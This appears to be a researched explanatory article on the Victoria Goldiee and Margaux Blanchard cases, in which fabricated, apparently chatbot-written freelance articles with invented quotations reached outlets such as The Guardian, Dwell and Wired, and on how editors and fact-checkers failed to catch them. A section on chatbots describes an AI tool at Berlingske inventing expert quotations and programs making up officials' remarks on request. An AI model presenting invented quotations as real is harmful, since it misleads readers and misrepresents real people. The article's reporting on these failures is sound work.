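# The "AI freelancer" exposed by The Local, and how AI fabrications get into the news

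## What happened, and how freelance articles get published

Magazines and news sites have published dozens of articles under the name Victoria Goldiee since 2022. In autumn 2025, The Local, a non-profit online magazine that covers health and social issues in Toronto, received a story proposal under the same name. The proposal quoted a Toronto doctor, who told the magazine she had never heard of the writer. Nicholas Hune-Brown, the magazine's executive editor, then contacted people quoted in Goldiee's earlier articles, and several denied that Goldiee had interviewed them. By the time The Local published his account in November 2025, four outlets had removed articles by Goldiee: The Guardian, the design magazine Dwell, the non-profit publication Outrider and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland.

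Hune-Brown suspects from the stock phrasing and false quotations that much of the text came from a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that writes by predicting likely words. Goldiee insisted that the interviews in the proposal were genuine, then stopped answering his emails, and nobody has established who the writer is. Journalists now use "AI freelancer" for an outside contributor whose work appears machine-written and whose identity or reporting is false. A person may still be behind the name.

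The press has covered the case several times, so the dates are easy to confuse. Hune-Brown invited proposals in late September 2025. The Scottish journal took its article down on 31 October, before the investigation came out. *Does Victoria Goldiee have some history for you?* (2025), a blog post of 21 November, discusses the investigation as recent news. On 30 June 2026, Nowakowski, Nuñez and Kokal (2026) covered the story in *Lake Effect Special 06/30/26* on WUWM, Milwaukee's public radio station. The station's edited interview with Hune-Brown, Nuñez's *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, followed on 1 July. It covers the aftermath and gives no new information about who Goldiee is.

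By that summer Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, was keeping a running list of cases in which AI use in the news had gone wrong. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) was still calling the list a "new page" in April 2026. The entry on Goldiee is listed under November 2025, when the events happened, but the list itself dates from the following spring.

### From pitch to invoice

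A freelance writer sells articles one at a time to outlets that do not employ them. The writer normally starts by sending a pitch, which is a short proposal, usually emailed, describing the story, why it is worth running and whom the writer will talk to. Some pitches are unsolicited, and others answer an open call, in which an outlet publicly invites ideas, often on a set theme. Hune-Brown had asked for stories about the privatisation of health care. An editor can judge from the pitch whether the idea suits the publication, and can quickly search to see whether someone else has already done it. Editors have mostly assumed that the sender had the idea and wrote the words. In *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026), an article on the Canadian news site The Tyee, Hune-Brown said he had assumed this for his whole career.

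If an editor likes the idea, they look at the writer's clips, the published articles a freelancer offers as proof of experience. The usual check is a web search, which can confirm that an outlet ran an article under that name, but not that anyone there met the writer or checked the article. A search for Goldiee's name brought up respectable publications. Hune-Brown searched for the name alongside the Canadian magazines mentioned in the pitch only after an editorial meeting had agreed to assign the story. He found nothing.

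A commission is the editor's agreement to take and pay for an article, and it settles the subject, length, deadline and fee. Freelancers on the science beat expect at least a dollar a word, according to Cutts (2026) in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*. Few writers do much interviewing before a commission, because no money is due until then. Goldiee claimed to have finished several interviews already, which made the pitch attractive at first but odd on reflection. The contract may oblige the writer to deliver original and accurate work, and Nuñez reports that The Local has since added a clause telling freelancers that the outlet does not use generative AI. Such clauses give the outlet grounds for complaint afterwards, but the editor learns nothing from them about the person who signs.

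The writer then reports the story out of the editor's sight and sends back a draft, so the editor sees quotations without having heard the conversations they came from. A weak draft can reveal the deception. Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's National Observer, commissioned an article from a stranger whose pitch suggested close knowledge of the country. The draft, he told Krichel, had no characters, no news hook and only unnamed sources. He ran it through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and dropped the piece. He admits it came close to publication.

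In editing, the editor mostly asks for changes to the text, such as a clearer opening or a missing explanation, and the writer supplies them. A writer who answers quickly and politely passes this stage easily, whether or not the interviews happened. In May 2025, the American technology magazine Wired published an article under the name Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online worlds, and later retracted it as an AI fabrication. Its editors had noticed "no alarms" during the edit, as Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Plausible quotations do not slow an edit down either. Joshua King, who edits the Scottish law journal, told The Local that the quotations Goldiee supplied matched "what I would have expected those quoted to have said".

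Fact-checking is the step meant to catch fabrication. Someone other than the author tests the article's claims, sources and quotations. In the most thorough version, the writer hands over a draft annotated with the source of every claim, along with contact details for the people in the story, and the checker contacts them. An interviewee who has never heard of the writer will usually say so at once, as the Toronto doctor did. Fact-checking is also the slowest and most expensive step in getting an article published, and many outlets skip it.

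When an article is published, readers see the byline and a short biography, and the writer gains a clip to use in the next pitch. The invoice, which often comes after publication, may be the first document in the process that has to match the writer's legal identity, because whoever pays the writer needs a name and an account that match. After Wired had published Blanchard's article, Blanchard could not provide enough information for its payments system and asked for PayPal or a cheque instead, which Tobitt reports made the editors suspicious. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, had also already published a columnist's article when it began to doubt the writer in April 2026, because the name on an invoice did not match the byline.

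In 2026, the news section of Science paid someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist, for an article. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, the magazine's editors and the people interviewed for the story had dealt with the impostor only by email. The pitch, draft, edits and interviews were all in writing, which a chatbot can produce in any quantity.

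### Fact-checked magazines and fast websites

The number of these steps an article goes through depends on the publication. The Local publishes four issues a year, plus some features and investigations in between, and its AI policy commits it to checking every story. A news website that depends on publishing many stories cannot work that way. Waugh (2026) reports an extreme case in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, in which one person was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site Quartz. Over an eight-hour day, that is less than ten minutes per story, which is not enough time to phone even one interviewee. Most websites work far more slowly, but at many of them one editor reads a freelance piece for sense and style and then publishes it.

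Hune-Brown thinks the difference decided where Goldiee could get into print. In a follow-up conversation with the editor of The Walrus, a Canadian magazine with its own fact-checkers, he said that neither of their publications would have run the articles that appeared elsewhere. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and he and his colleagues had agreed to assign the pitch. Still, the claim is plausible for the articles with invented interviews, because a checker would have reached the people he reached and heard the same denials. It is weaker for a first-person essay with no quotations, such as the one in The Guardian, because a checker would have nobody to call.

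A magazine known for fact-checking may not have checked a particular article. Wired has a research desk, and its managers say that first-time contributors should generally get both a fact-check and a "top edit", a second reading by a more senior editor, but the Blanchard article got neither. Fact-checking can also miss a false identity. When Science removed the article by the false Williams, its editors had found no specific error in it, so someone checking the science could have approved every sentence without learning that the author was an impostor.

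### How a chatbot produces a false quotation

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train on an enormous quantity of text to estimate what comes next from the words so far. To write, the model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Further training adjusts the model so that its output follows instructions and reads like a helpful answer.

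Suppose a user asks a language model for a feature on the troubles of rural law firms, with comment from a professor. In the news features the model was trained on, a paragraph about a problem is often followed by a sentence or two of measured opinion in quotation marks, then "said" with a name and a title. Each of these parts makes the next one likely. If the professor is real and has published on the subject, her name also makes the arguments she is known for more likely, so the quotation will tend to match her actual views. Newspaper readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody said the words, but the model predicts them like any other character, and nothing in that process requires that the professor ever said them.

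When a chatbot presents false content as fact, this is called hallucination. Tobitt includes an unusually clear example in the tracker, from the Danish newspaper Berlingske in May 2026. A journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article. The tool never received the article but produced quotations anyway, and the newspaper later had to cut seven paragraphs. Apparently nobody at the newspaper had intended to invent a source.

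A user can also ask the program to invent quotes. In an article that Fortune (2024) carried, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, described how a user can give the program a criminal affidavit and request a news story about the case with quotes from local officials. The program takes the facts from the affidavit and makes up the officials' remarks.

Many chatbots can now search the web as they write and copy genuine quotations from the pages they find. That reduces the risk of invented quotations, but a genuine quotation does not prove that the writer interviewed anyone. Two quotations in the false Williams's article for Science came from stories by other journalists. It is unknown whether software or a person copied them. Cutts cautions that there is no conclusive evidence that the impostor used AI, although a detector classed one of the emailed pitches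 as entirely machine-written.

### What "AI freelancer" can mean

The phrase runs together three situations that call for different suspicions.

Sometimes a real writer works under their own name but hides the use of AI. Alex Preston, a freelance reviewer for The New York Times, admitted in March 2026 that an AI tool had put material from a Guardian review into his draft. His editors knew who he was, but they did not know how he had produced the text, and checking his identity would not have revealed it.

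In other cases, a person poses as an invented writer, with a made-up name, a biography and perhaps an AI-generated portrait. Blanchard looks like one of these, and so do seven false bylines linked to Iran. Tobitt records that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traced them to accounts there, whose users typed their instructions in Persian and placed almost 100 articles. The Science impostor used a similar method but borrowed a living journalist's name and career.

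No case on record is known to have involved a program that found the open call, wrote the pitch, answered the editor and collected the fee with nobody directing it, despite what the phrase "AI freelancer" suggests. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, could by now handle most of that correspondence, but when editors have insisted on a conversation, a person has tended to turn up. Hune-Brown spoke to a woman on the phone. After three near-identical pitches reached The Tyee within three minutes, Krichel got a young man on video who said that he lived in Nigeria and did not use AI to write them. Tom Zeller Jr., editor of the science magazine Undark, writes in Columbia Journalism Review that the magazine pressed another sender into a call and found a young woman, possibly a child, who said she was in Pakistan and did not know the material in her own pitch.

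Three calls cannot settle the cases in which editors only exchanged emails. Zeller describes the false Williams as "a person (or persons)", and somebody received the money from Science. The evidence so far points to people who hide their use of AI and people who run false identities. Goldiee could belong to either group. In July 2026, Nuñez was still asking whether the name stood for one person, several or an AI persona. Hune-Brown at first suspected a content farm, a business that mass-produces articles under many bylines. A week after publishing his investigation, he told The Walrus's editor that he had come to believe "a real individual" was behind the name. He does not know whether that individual is called Victoria Goldiee.

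## How The Local investigated Victoria Goldiee

Hune-Brown had not planned to write about Goldiee. The Local covers Toronto, and a freelancer with bylines in London and New York falls outside its subject. He told the podcaster Dexter Thomas in WIRED's *Introducing Kill Switch Podcast* (2026) that he began checking her articles out of curiosity, and he ended up with a spreadsheet of more than two dozen. His article for The Local remains the main source on the case. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one editor who was nearly deceived himself, although several publications later looked into their own Goldiee articles and retracted them.

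### The pitch and the first checks

Hune-Brown announced his open call on the social network Bluesky. Within a week he had a flood of proposals from around the world, many of them plainly unsuited to a Toronto magazine. Goldiee's looked better. She wanted to write about "membership medicine", in which patients pay doctors directly for a premium service, and she compared the plans to Netflix and Amazon Prime. Canadians get essential care free, so the spread of paid plans is a current political issue, and Goldiee proposed to ask what they meant for a public system committed to treating everyone.

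Goldiee introduced herself as a contributor to The Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, and to the magazines The Walrus and Maisonneuve. She also seemed to have done much of the reporting already. She described conversations with a 42-year-old consultant in Vancouver and a 58-year-old construction worker in Hamilton, Ontario, and she quoted Danielle Martin, a Toronto physician, calling membership medicine "a creeping form of privatization".

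The magazine was offering about 2,000 dollars for the article. After the meeting where it decided to assign the piece, Hune-Brown looked more closely at the writer. He first wondered where she lived, because The Local needed someone who could report in Toronto, and she had written as a resident of England in The Guardian and as an American in American magazines. He also wondered how she had managed to talk to four people within a week or two of the call. These first doubts had nothing to do with AI, and he could think of innocent explanations. Plenty of writers publish abroad, and a journalism student might be reusing old interviews.

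It was harder to explain why a search found none of her Canadian articles, because Goldiee had named three outlets. An empty search is still weak evidence on its own, since some magazine articles never go online and websites lose old pages. Then a colleague who knew Martin emailed her, and Martin replied that she had never heard of Goldiee.

Hune-Brown wrote to Goldiee to ask whether the quotations came from her own interviews and whether she could send some clips. She replied at length the next day, saying she had conducted the interviews over the past few weeks. As a sample, she linked to Lab Insider, a newsletter from The Walrus that she claimed to write regularly, but her name was not on it. Tracie Jones of The Walrus told Hune-Brown that Goldiee did not write the newsletter. Carmine Starnino, the magazine's editor-in-chief, later confirmed in *The Phantom Writer Who Fooled the Internet*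 (2025) that she had never written for The Walrus. Editors at The Globe and Mail and Maisonneuve did not believe she had written for them either.

That was enough reason to reject the pitch. Martin and Jones were both in a position to know, neither had an obvious reason to lie, and Goldiee had claimed the opposite in writing. But Hune-Brown had trusted her because of her published articles, and he did not yet know whether those were more reliable.

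### Emails to the people she had quoted

He searched online for the ordinary people in an article by Goldiee and emailed the better-known people to ask whether they had spoken to her.

Hune-Brown started with the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, which had published Goldiee's feature on law firms disappearing from the Highlands in September 2025. She had quoted several rural residents, a lawyer, a retired professor and the Scottish government's Cabinet Secretary for Justice and Home Affairs. Hune-Brown could find none of the residents, but this proves little, because many private people leave no trace online. He also concluded that the lawyer was probably fictitious. That is more suspicious, because the Law Society runs a public directory of solicitors, so a practising one should be easy to trace. The Cabinet Secretary did not reply.

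Elaine Sutherland, professor emerita at the University of Stirling, wrote that the quotation had not come from her and that, as far as she could recall, she had never met or spoken to Goldiee. She added that the quotation was the sort of thing she might say. Hune-Brown later encountered the same reaction again.

Hune-Brown next looked at an article by Goldiee that Dwell had published in October, on how to use the neglected corners of a home. It was full of shopping links and quoted ten prominent designers and architects from Japan, England, California and elsewhere. Hune-Brown thought an editor should have wondered why anyone would interview ten people of that standing about where to put a credenza. Representatives of the designer Beata Heuman and the architect Barbara Bestor told him that neither had spoken to Goldiee. The designer Young Huh denied both giving an interview and saying the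 line attributed to her, which compared corners to little secrets. Sally Augustin, whom Goldiee had also quoted, did not remember an interview and found nothing from Goldiee in her inbox, but she would not rule it out and did not object to the words. On the podcast, Hune-Brown spoke as if all ten had denied being interviewed, but his article reports only the three denials and Augustin's uncertain answer.

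In a 2024 Outrider article on climate change memes, Goldiee quoted Juliet Pinto as a professor of psychology at Pennsylvania State University. Pinto is a professor of communications there, and she told Hune-Brown that she had not spoken to any reporter about the research in question. Goldiee also quoted a Terry Collins, supposedly a climate scientist at the University of California, but Hune-Brown found no such person. A Terry Collins who directs an institute of green science at Carnegie Mellon University said he had never communicated with Goldiee. His denial is weaker evidence than Pinto's because Goldiee may have meant someone else, or no real person at all.

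The false quotations are the best-supported finding in the investigation. Six people, two of them through representatives, had disowned interviews in three published articles. Any one of them might have forgotten a short conversation, but it is much harder to believe that all six did. They also had little motive to pretend, since the remarks were too bland to embarrass them, and Sutherland even recognised the opinions as her own. The wrong job title for Pinto also suggests that no interview took place, because reporters usually ask the people they interview what they do.

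At PS, a lifestyle site formerly called PopSugar, the problem was alleged copying. Goldiee's online portfolio linked to two articles there, but PS had already replaced both with a short note about its editorial standards. Nancy Einhart, a former editor at the site, recalled that the articles had borrowed far too heavily from work published elsewhere, though this rests on her memory alone. Einhart also said that Hune-Brown was the third editor in a couple of months to contact her about Goldiee. The note did not explain what was wrong with the articles, so each editor had to ask her privately.

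### The phone call

About two weeks after the pitch arrived, Hune-Brown asked to talk to Goldiee about her story, an ordinary step towards commissioning a freelancer. She agreed to a video call, but ten minutes before it was due to start, she emailed to say she would join by phone.

The caller was cheerful and sounded to him like a young woman with an African accent. When he asked where in Toronto she lived, she said "Bloor", one of the city's main commercial streets. On the podcast, he compared this to a New Yorker answering "Broadway". When he asked about the story, she described it in more or less the words of the pitch, as if she had it in front of her.

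He then put a series of inconsistencies to her, starting with the mild ones, hoping she would eventually drop the pretence and explain herself. She had an answer for each. When he told her that Martin did not remember speaking to her, she said her personal assistant had conducted the interview. That might just explain why Martin did not know Goldiee's name, but it contradicts Goldiee's email saying she had done the interviews herself. She said he could not find her Canadian articles because most of them were in print, and that she wrote so much for British publications because she had moved to Canada only that year. She said the articles at PS had gone because the editor responsible had left and the site had deleted everything that editor had handled. Einhart had indeed left PS, but gave a quite different reason for the removals.

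Five minutes into the call, Hune-Brown raised the Scottish article. He told Goldiee that he had emailed the professor she quoted, and that the professor denied speaking to her. There was a silence, and he realised she had hung up. In the podcast that WIRED shared in March 2026, he said he had not heard from her since.

An honest person might also hang up on a work call that had turned into an interrogation. But a reporter whose quotation is disputed can usually produce some evidence, such as a recording, notes or the email that arranged the interview. Goldiee offered none, on the phone or afterwards. The call showed that someone was willing to speak as Victoria Goldiee, but not that the same person had written the emails or the articles.

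### What became of the articles

Within days, her portfolio disappeared from the web. Her page on Muck Rack, a site that lists journalists' published work, went private, and an X account in her name disappeared too. Meanwhile, Hune-Brown was writing to the publications that had run her work, and one after another they took articles down.

King, the Scottish journal's editor, gave the fullest public explanation in the Law Society of Scotland's *An important correction and apology to Journal readers*. He concluded "on the balance of the evidence available" that the quotations were probably fabricated, and said Goldiee had broken her contract. He had also written to apologise to the people she misquoted.

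The evidence varies a good deal from one article to the next:

| Outlet and article | Evidence | What became of it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrider, climate change memes (2024) | Pinto denied an interview and had the wrong job title; the only Terry Collins whom Hune-Brown traced had never been in touch with Goldiee | Page gone, without explanation | Strong on Pinto, weaker on Collins |
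| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, Highland law firms (September 2025) | Sutherland denied the quotation; Hune-Brown could not trace the lawyer or the residents | Removed, with an apology from the editor | Strong |
| Dwell, neglected corners (October 2025) | Three denials; a fourth person could not remember | Retracted after an internal investigation | Strong |
| The Guardian, essay on underground music (autumn 2025) | No quotations to check; the English setting clashes with her other accounts of her life | Removed pending review | Circumstantial |
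| PS, two articles | A former editor recalled heavy copying from other publications | Removed before Hune-Brown's inquiry | Moderate, and for copying only |
| Vogue Philippines, interview with the actor Nico Santos | Santos's publicist confirmed that the interview took place | No removal reported | Good evidence that the interview was genuine |
| Architectural Digest, rooms inspired by Korean dramas | Goldiee quoted an elusive production designer; the magazine did not answer questions | The Local reports no removal | Untested |

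The Santos interview shows that not everything published under the name was invented, because somebody calling herself Victoria Goldiee did talk to a working actor. Thomas also looked into three articles she wrote for Business Insider, each told by one person about their own life. As far as he could tell, those people exist, and he thought the articles were a bit boring but legitimate.

Hune-Brown could not confirm all his suspicions. He doubted that Goldiee's *Architectural Digest* piece included a real interview with a Korean production designer who is famously hard to reach, but neither the magazine nor the designer answered him. Her *Guardian* essay has no interviews to check. In it, she describes discovering music in England, with a Somali football league in east London and fried chicken shops open after midnight, and argues that real culture grows in real places, away from algorithms.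 Readers praised it warmly in the comments. If she never lived in England, the whole essay is false, but Hune-Brown was not sure whether she had.

In October 2025, dozens of small American newspapers carried an even less promising article, a list of slang from Black Twitter. It has no interviews or personal story, and Hune-Brown wrote that nobody could know whether AI had produced it.

His published investigation covered only part of her work. Author pages titled *Victoria Goldiee* have also appeared at the personal finance publisher Kiplinger, the website builder Wix and the peacebuilding site Peace Insight, all with nearly the same biography about untold stories and underrepresented communities. Another, at Passionfruit, lists a February 2023 article about the fashion creator Aliyah Bah, who, according to the summary, discussed her rise. Bah could presumably say whether she spoke to Goldiee,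 but nobody seems to have published her answer. Goldiee's name alone doesn't show that these articles are fake, but it would be rash to assume they are sound.

### The case for AI

Hune-Brown first suspected a chatbot when he reread the pitch. Goldiee had explained in formulaic sentences why the story mattered, why it was timely and why it suited his readers. Thomas objected on the podcast that he had written pitches in similar language. Hune-Brown conceded the point and said he had no good way of spotting AI text. He had relied instead on the made-up quotations and bylines.

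Those are good evidence of dishonesty but weaker evidence of AI use, because people were inventing sources long before chatbots. The American reporters Stephen Glass and Jayson Blair were exposed for fabrication in 1998 and 2003. The mixture of errors in Goldiee's articles is more suggestive of AI. She quoted ordinary people whom nobody could trace alongside real experts, gave some of the experts the wrong job, and had them voice opinions close to the ones they held. A language model asked for a feature with expert comment will readily make those mistakes, but a careless person working from search results could make them too, though it would take longer.

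Hune-Brown also points to the number of pitches. After his article came out, dozens of editors told him that Goldiee had approached them, often with an idea that fitted their publication fairly well, and he argues that nobody could have worked on that scale without AI. This is a reasonable argument about the pitches, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI wrote a particular article, and the copying that Einhart remembered at PS would not have required AI.

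Nobody has produced evidence that would settle whether Goldiee used AI, such as an admission or a record of what she typed into a chatbot. The editors who retracted her work have been careful. Dwell's notice refers only to editorial standards, and King only remarked on "rapidly evolving technology". Other accounts are more confident. In its follow-up, The Local described the false quotations as "possibly created using AI", and by July 2026 Nuñez was calling them "likely" AI creations. Tangermann had already stated AI use as fact in the headline *Journalist Caught Publishing Fake Articles Generated by AI*, relying on Hune-Brown's article and no new evidence. (Tangermann discloses that the technology site he writes for, Futurism, shares a parent company with Dwell.) AI use is the most likely explanation for much of what Hune-Brown found, but it remains an inference, and a much weaker one for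 the older articles.

### The 2022 article and the question of identity

One of the earliest articles that Hune-Brown found under the name Victoria Goldiee dates from May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It appeared on the website Black Ballad and is about the misery of going online and seeing other people do better. The writer complains of "immense pressure to be productive" and describes people like her as tired and trying to get through each day. The grammar is shaky and the phrasing awkward, and Hune-Brown thought the article expressed a real person's feelings.

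The date does not entirely rule out AI, because companies were already selling writing tools built on earlier language models. But those tools tended to produce smoother prose than this, so the clumsiness makes a human author more likely. Two of the three Business Insider articles also predate ChatGPT, which supposedly made the fraud possible, so whoever created the byline probably did not do so to sell chatbot text. Hune-Brown noticed that Goldiee's later work was much more polished. That would be expected if she had started using a chatbot, though three years of practice and editing can also improve a writer.

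He also saw the same interests, including Korean dramas and Afrobeats, recur over the years, which persuaded him that one person was behind the name. The argument is fair but not strong, because both subjects were popular with editors and a group sharing a byline might keep to topics that had sold before.

Hune-Brown believes the writer comes from Nigeria, or still lives there, based on details in her writing and on social media accounts that have since disappeared. But her writing is a poor guide to her life. She told Hune-Brown that she lived in Toronto, wrote about growing into English music scenes for The Guardian, and wrote elsewhere as an American. In another article she praised the daily specials at a restaurant in Ghana, and she has also listed herself as living in Nigeria. Travel could explain some of this, but hardly all of it, and if she invented most of her ties to these places,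 she could have invented the one to Nigeria too. Hune-Brown presents his view as a belief, and it should be treated as one. The accent he heard over a crackling phone line adds very little evidence. The outlets that paid her may have better evidence in their payment records, but none of them has published any.

### What other editors reported

In the days after publication, editors around the world wrote to Hune-Brown about their own dealings with Goldiee. Most had only received pitches. Their publications included the science journal Nature, the Financial Times, a Grand Prix racing magazine and a new books publication in Oakland. Goldiee had also pitched Starnino and several of his colleagues at The Walrus, the magazine she was claiming to write for. Staff at The Pickup, a local outlet in Oklahoma, had discussed and rejected her pitch on the Tulsa Sound, a regional style of music, as they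 recount in *What Do You Do When a Scam Journalist Pitches an AI-Generated Story*.

Other editors had come closer to publishing her. The editor of a small Indigenous-led newsroom on the West Coast had assigned Goldiee a story earlier that week. An American editor was working on her draft about people living on public land, which Goldiee said drew on her own years in a van. The editor then searched Goldiee's name again and found Hune-Brown's article. On the podcast, Hune-Brown called the outlet "Republic" and said the story had reached a second draft. He probably meant RE:PUBLIC, a non-profit news organisation covering America's public lands, which announced its launch in September 2025.

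Hune-Brown's phone call took place in October, and his article appeared in November. If one editor was still commissioning Goldiee the week it appeared, and another was still editing her work, then whoever used the name had apparently carried on for about a month after hanging up on him and taking down the portfolio.

Southwest Contemporary, an American arts magazine, also nearly accepted a pitch from Goldiee. Its open call that autumn drew more than a hundred responses, and hers stood out because she referred to real artists and projects that the editors wanted to cover. They were about to put her story on the calendar, according to Southwest Contemporary's *Ghost Roads*, when the publisher, Lauren Tresp, looked up her name and said, "Oh no." A few weeks earlier, the same search would have brought up The Guardian and Dwell, and would probably have reassured Tresp. Hune-Brown's article made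 a web search an effective check, but only for Goldiee's name.

The most important later finding came from Stanford Social Innovation Review, an American journal about non-profits and social change. Its *Notice of Retraction* (2025), dated 1 December, reported that Goldiee had not spoken to the cofounders of ScholarX, an education crowdfunding venture she had written about, and that her article contained several misrepresentations. This adds a fourth published article with false or missing interviews. The finding does not depend on Hune-Brown's emails, because the editors checked the article themselves after receiving reports about her other work. The Pickup also states that Architectural Digest and The Cut, New York Magazine's style and culture site, retracted work by Goldiee, but Hune-Brown reported neither retraction, and no notice from either publication has come to light.

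Goldiee has not publicly answered the allegations, except possibly in *The Talented Ms. Goldiee* (2026), a 5 March episode of the podcast Question Everything. The listing names her and Nicholas Hune-Brown as guests, which could mean that she talked to the producers or only that listeners hear her voice from the original call. The description mentions no new interview. Four months later, Hune-Brown told Nuñez that Goldiee had more or less disappeared from the internet after their call, and he still referred to her as "whoever this person was".

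## How chatbot-written pitches win commissions

The Local agreed to assign Goldiee's story because it matched the open call so well. Chatbots make such matches easy to produce. In an open call, an editor publicly describes the subjects they want, and often the tone, while the magazine's website shows what the editor has bought before. The sender pastes some of this into a chatbot and asks for a story idea. The model bases its answer on that text, so it produces an idea that fits the editor's request, with a subject, a few characters and a headline. To the editor, this looks like a pitch from someone who has read the magazine closely.

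In the summer of 2025, Steve Dinneen, who edits the magazine of the London newspaper City AM, gave ChatGPT his last few issues and asked it for feature ideas. He writes in City AM's *Mass hallucinations* that it produced two ideas "worryingly close" to stories he was already considering. He began to wonder how many of the pitches he had accepted over the years had started the same way.

Sometimes the copying is much cruder. An editor at a well-known magazine of long reportage told Tobitt anonymously about a pitch from Margaux Blanchard, the false name behind Wired's retracted article. The pitch suited the magazine but was very general, so the editor asked for a reporting plan and a list of sources. Blanchard's answers repeated words and phrases from the editor's own emails. The editor turned the idea down and made up an example to show what the magazine would have wanted. Blanchard replied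 that she now understood, and sent a plan to interview the made-up example. A quick search showed that several of her other proposed interviewees did not exist either.

The mistake is easier to understand if somebody pasted the whole exchange into a chatbot and asked for a plan that would satisfy the editor, because the example was the most specific thing in the exchange. A careless person could also have made it by misreading the email.

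### Blanchard's invented town

In early August 2025, Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, who had recently founded Dispatch, a publication for long-form reporting. The story was about Gravemont, a former mining town in rural Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators. According to the pitch, scientists, former police officers and former miners worked there with real corpses in staged rooms. Blanchard said she was right for the job because she had "clearance contacts in forensic circles" and had reported on hidden training sites before. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Furedi immediately thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, but otherwise found it the "perfect Dispatch pitch".

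Furedi could find nothing about Gravemont online, so he asked how she had heard of it. She replied that she wasn't surprised, because the town "doesn't advertise itself". She wrote that she had heard of it from a retired pathologist while working on something else, and had pieced the rest together from public records requests, former trainees and hints in conference materials. She said that none of the documents named the town, but that a former miner had confirmed the story.

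It is a good answer. A town that nobody has written about would be a scoop, so the lack of evidence becomes a selling point. The answer also lists the steps a competent investigative reporter would take, which a language model could have learned from articles about how reporters work.

Furedi then asked to see the records requests, and asked what she charged and how long she would need. Blanchard proposed spending five to seven days in Gravemont, a town that does not exist, for 670 dollars, which would hardly cover a week's travel and lodging. She ignored the question about the requests, which she could have forwarded in a minute if she had filed any. On 15 August Furedi accused her by email of publishing fabricated stories, and she did not reply. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which began looking into the articles Blanchard had already published.

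### Wired and the internet weddings

The best-known of them was in Wired, which Blanchard had offered a feature on "the rise of hyper-niche internet weddings". The pitch had an odd online subculture, good pictures and a larger point about love and identity, and Wired's managers later wrote that it could not have suited the magazine better. According to the part of Wired's statement that Roush (2025) reprints in *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer*, an editor assigned the article after some discussion of framing and rates, and it ran on 7 May 2025. Mashable and Fast Company followed it up, and Mashable called it a "charming feature".

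One of the people in the article was Jessica Hu, a 34-year-old officiant in Chicago who had supposedly become known for conducting ceremonies on the streaming site Twitch and in virtual worlds. Press Gazette could not find her, even though someone who sells wedding ceremonies online needs to be easy for customers to find.

Wired first became suspicious when Blanchard asked to be paid by PayPal or cheque. An editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. The editors then went back over the details and exchanged more emails with Blanchard, and the head of the research desk made further checks. About two weeks after publication, Wired replaced the article with a note saying that it did not meet the magazine's editorial standards. Wired has since called it an AI fabrication. The evidence for fabrication is strong, but Wired has not explained how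 it knows that AI was involved.

The note mentioned neither AI nor a false identity, so it gave other editors no reason to be wary of Blanchard. She pitched City AM on 21 July and Dispatch about two weeks later. Wired did not tell the full story until 21 August, after Press Gazette published its investigation.

### The other outlets

Press Gazette found Blanchard's work at five more publications. The subjects have little in common except that each suited the outlet that ran it:

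- Business Insider published two first-person essays in April, one about remote work and parenthood and the other about having a first child at 45.
- SFGate, a Californian news site, ran a feature on Disneyland "superfans".
- Naked Politics, a British site for young people, paid £75 for an article about teenagers waiting for mental health care.
- Cone, a British magazine about independent music and art, published a piece on streetwear labels that make their own print magazines.
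- Index on Censorship, a British organisation that campaigns for free expression, printed an article in its magazine about the dangers facing journalists in Guatemala.

Index described Blanchard as a freelancer who covered human rights, although none of her other known articles was on that subject. Her biography, like her story ideas, had apparently been tailored to the publication.

Most of the articles named and quoted people whom Press Gazette could not trace. SFGate's quoted Kayla Reed, supposedly a 28-year-old who made Disneyland videos for more than 100,000 followers. The closest match was a woman with 230 followers who had once posted about taking her children to Disneyland. All five outlets took the articles down after Press Gazette contacted them or published its findings, and Business Insider did so within two and a half hours of the first query. Index on Censorship had warned about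 AI impersonation for years, but acknowledged in *Will artificial intelligence be the death of journalism?* (2025) that Blanchard had deceived it too.

Days later an account in Blanchard's name appeared on X to protest her innocence. Its portrait showed a different woman from the one editors had seen in her emails. The account's operator soon gave his name as Andrew Frelon, a pseudonym of Tim Boucher, who works on web safety policy in Quebec. He claimed to have built an AI system that spotted or invented trends, then wrote and sent pitches "mostly without intervention". Nobody has established who wrote as Blanchard, and Tobitt (2025), in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*, treats Boucher's claim with great scepticism. That scepticism is justified, because Boucher had tagged his confession "satire" and "fiction", and that July he had fooled Rolling Stone by posing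 as the spokesman for an AI-generated band.

### Business Insider's larger clear-out

After removing Blanchard's two essays, Business Insider reviewed its other contributors and deleted dozens more articles in early September. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* counts at least 34, all personal essays, published under 13 bylines between April 2024 and August 2025. Business Insider pays $200 to $300 for a personal essay.

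Other counts are higher. One is 38, and Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers* (2025) puts the total at "upward of 40". These can all be right, because The Daily Beast's 34 is a minimum and leaves out Blanchard's two, so the true total is at least 36. If the count of 38 also leaves them out, the total is 40. The exact number remains uncertain because Business Insider's spokesperson declined to comment beyond an internal note from the editor-in-chief.

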